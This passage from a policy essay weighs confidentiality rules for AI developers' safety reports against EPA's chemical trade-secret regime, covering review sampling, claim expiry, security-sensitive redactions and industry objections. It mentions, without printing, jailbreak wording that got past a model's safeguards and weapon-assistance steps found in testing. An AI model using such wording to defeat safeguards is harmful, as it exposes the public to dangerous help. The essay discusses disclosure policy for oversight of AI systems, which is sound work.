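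The case for sampled review is weaker, again because there are so few developers. If ten developers each published six reports a year with eight claims in each, the agency would receive 480 claims. At two days a claim, the same guess as for EPA's reviews, four or five people could check every one. At 20 days a claim, which highly technical material might need, full review would take about 44 people and a 25% sample about 11. But a single unjustified claim would then have a 75% chance of escaping review. A developer that cared about hiding one bad result would accept the risk of review, particularly if the only penalty was having to publish the result. EPA reviews every claim that hides the name of a chemical on the market. An AI agency should similarly check every claim that hides a model's identity, a dangerous capability or a failed safeguard, and sample the rest.

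The ten-year expiry rule fits AI evaluations worst. A claim on this report would last until January 2037, but the model would be replaced long before then, perhaps within months of its release. The developer might not have the text by 2037 either, because the state laws let it destroy redacted material after five years. A better rule would end commercial claims when the developer withdraws the model or two years after release, whichever came first, unless the developer showed that the information was still valuable. A training method still used for newer models might qualify for this exception, but a two-year-old score almost certainly would not.

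All four rules also depend on the agency having the complete report. TSCA's confidentiality rules govern information that companies give to EPA, whereas the state AI laws mostly govern documents that developers publish themselves. California's officials therefore have no complete report to review, or to release when a claim expires.

### Secrets that are dangerous to publish

The two plainly bad results in the table, the weapon steps and the wording that defeats the safeguards, arise because the Lautenberg Act's confidentiality test covers harm to the company's competitive position but not other dangers of disclosure. Wording that gets past a safeguard may be worth nothing to a competitor, in which case an honest company official could not certify that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. Congress had little need to address other dangers, since data such as the number of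 malformed rat pups at each dose would hardly help anyone hurt people.

Commercial and security secrets need different rules because disclosing them harms different people. If a rival learns how much computing power a developer used, the developer loses money. The public may reasonably decide that safety information is worth that loss, and the developer can publish the figure whenever it likes. But if someone learns how to get a model's help with a weapon, strangers may die, and the developer's consent to disclosure does not protect them. The state laws treat both kinds of secret alike, since they provide that a developer "may" redact information for public safety but do not require it to.

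Most commercial secrets about a model lose value as newer models overtake it, but the steps in a weapons project stay dangerous after the developer retires the model that helped with them. Wording that works on one model may also work on its successor, and a model whose weights are public or stolen can remain in use indefinitely. A fixed confidentiality term could therefore be far too long for the training figure and far too short for the weapon steps. Security claims need periodic review with no automatic release.

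A rule that makes only trade-secret claims harder to sustain would give developers a reason to call everything a security risk. Hattingh's public-interest limit restricts only trade-secret redactions, and his procedure lets an attorney general challenge only "a claim to trade secrecy", so a developer that lost on those grounds could redact the same paragraph again for public safety. A reviewer therefore has to be able to question both kinds of claim. For public-safety claims, she would ask what harmful act the detail would make easier, whether it is already available elsewhere, and whether a vaguer description would inform the public almost as well.

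In the invented report, the developer could publish the scores and say that the steps covered planning, materials and production without listing them. It could also disclose that the safeguards failed 4 times in 100 but leave out the wording. The public would learn how dangerous the model was and roughly how well the safeguards worked, but it could not check the test itself, so someone else would have to.

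Kolt and colleagues argued in 2024 for reporting safety information to several audiences, with the type of information determining who receives it. Details of how a developer builds its models would go only to government. Evaluation results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts able to keep them secure, and to other developers that share their own information in return. For example, it would be useful for other developers to see the wording that got past the safeguards, because their models may have the same weakness. The 2016 reform gave independent scientists no such access to confidential chemical data.

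The division is not always clear. The paper acknowledges that a technique for making a model behave as intended can be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, and it does not settle who should see it. Someone would have to decide case by case, and each additional person who knows a dangerous detail makes a leak more likely.

### Developers' objections

Leaks are also the industry's most concrete objection. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said that a federal bill's auditing and data-sharing requirements "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". The bill would have had licensed verification organizations audit developers, as the FRONTIER Act would. An office that held the unredacted documents of every leading developer would be an attractive target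 for thieves.

Reading the documents on the developer's premises reduces the risk, and Illinois already lets developers insist on this for auditors. It would work less well for an official who had to compare ten developers' claims or defend a decision in court. A reasonable compromise is for the office to keep the documents that matter for safety findings and inspect the rest on site. Model weights should stay with the developer in any case, since nobody needs them to decide whether a paragraph deserves protection. (Hattingh suggests exempting weights from disclosure explicitly, though he notes that some research into a model's risks may require access to them.)

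Developers can also object that a rule about what is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" is too vague to follow. EPA's trouble with "substantial risk" suggests they have a point. Hattingh prefers a general principle because nobody can list in advance everything that will matter, but he would let the law add specific categories, such as descriptions of testing techniques that developers must always publish. He expects the burden to be small because the developer makes the first decision about what to disclose. It would have to disclose a secret only if it concluded that the public needed the information, that no other form of disclosure would do, and that no other ground justified a redaction. This is a fair answer for a conscientious developer, but one that wants to hide something would, rightly, be burdened by the challenge procedure.

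Developers may investigate less, or write less down, if they know that safety findings will become public. As with TSCA's reporting duty, a power to require particular tests would help, and so would auditors who can read working papers as well as finished reports. The disincentive may be weaker than it was for chemicals. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently, before any state required it. Voluntary publication also weakens some future trade-secret claims, because a developer that has published one model's score on a dangerous-capability evaluation will struggle to explain why the next model's score on the same evaluation is a trade secret.
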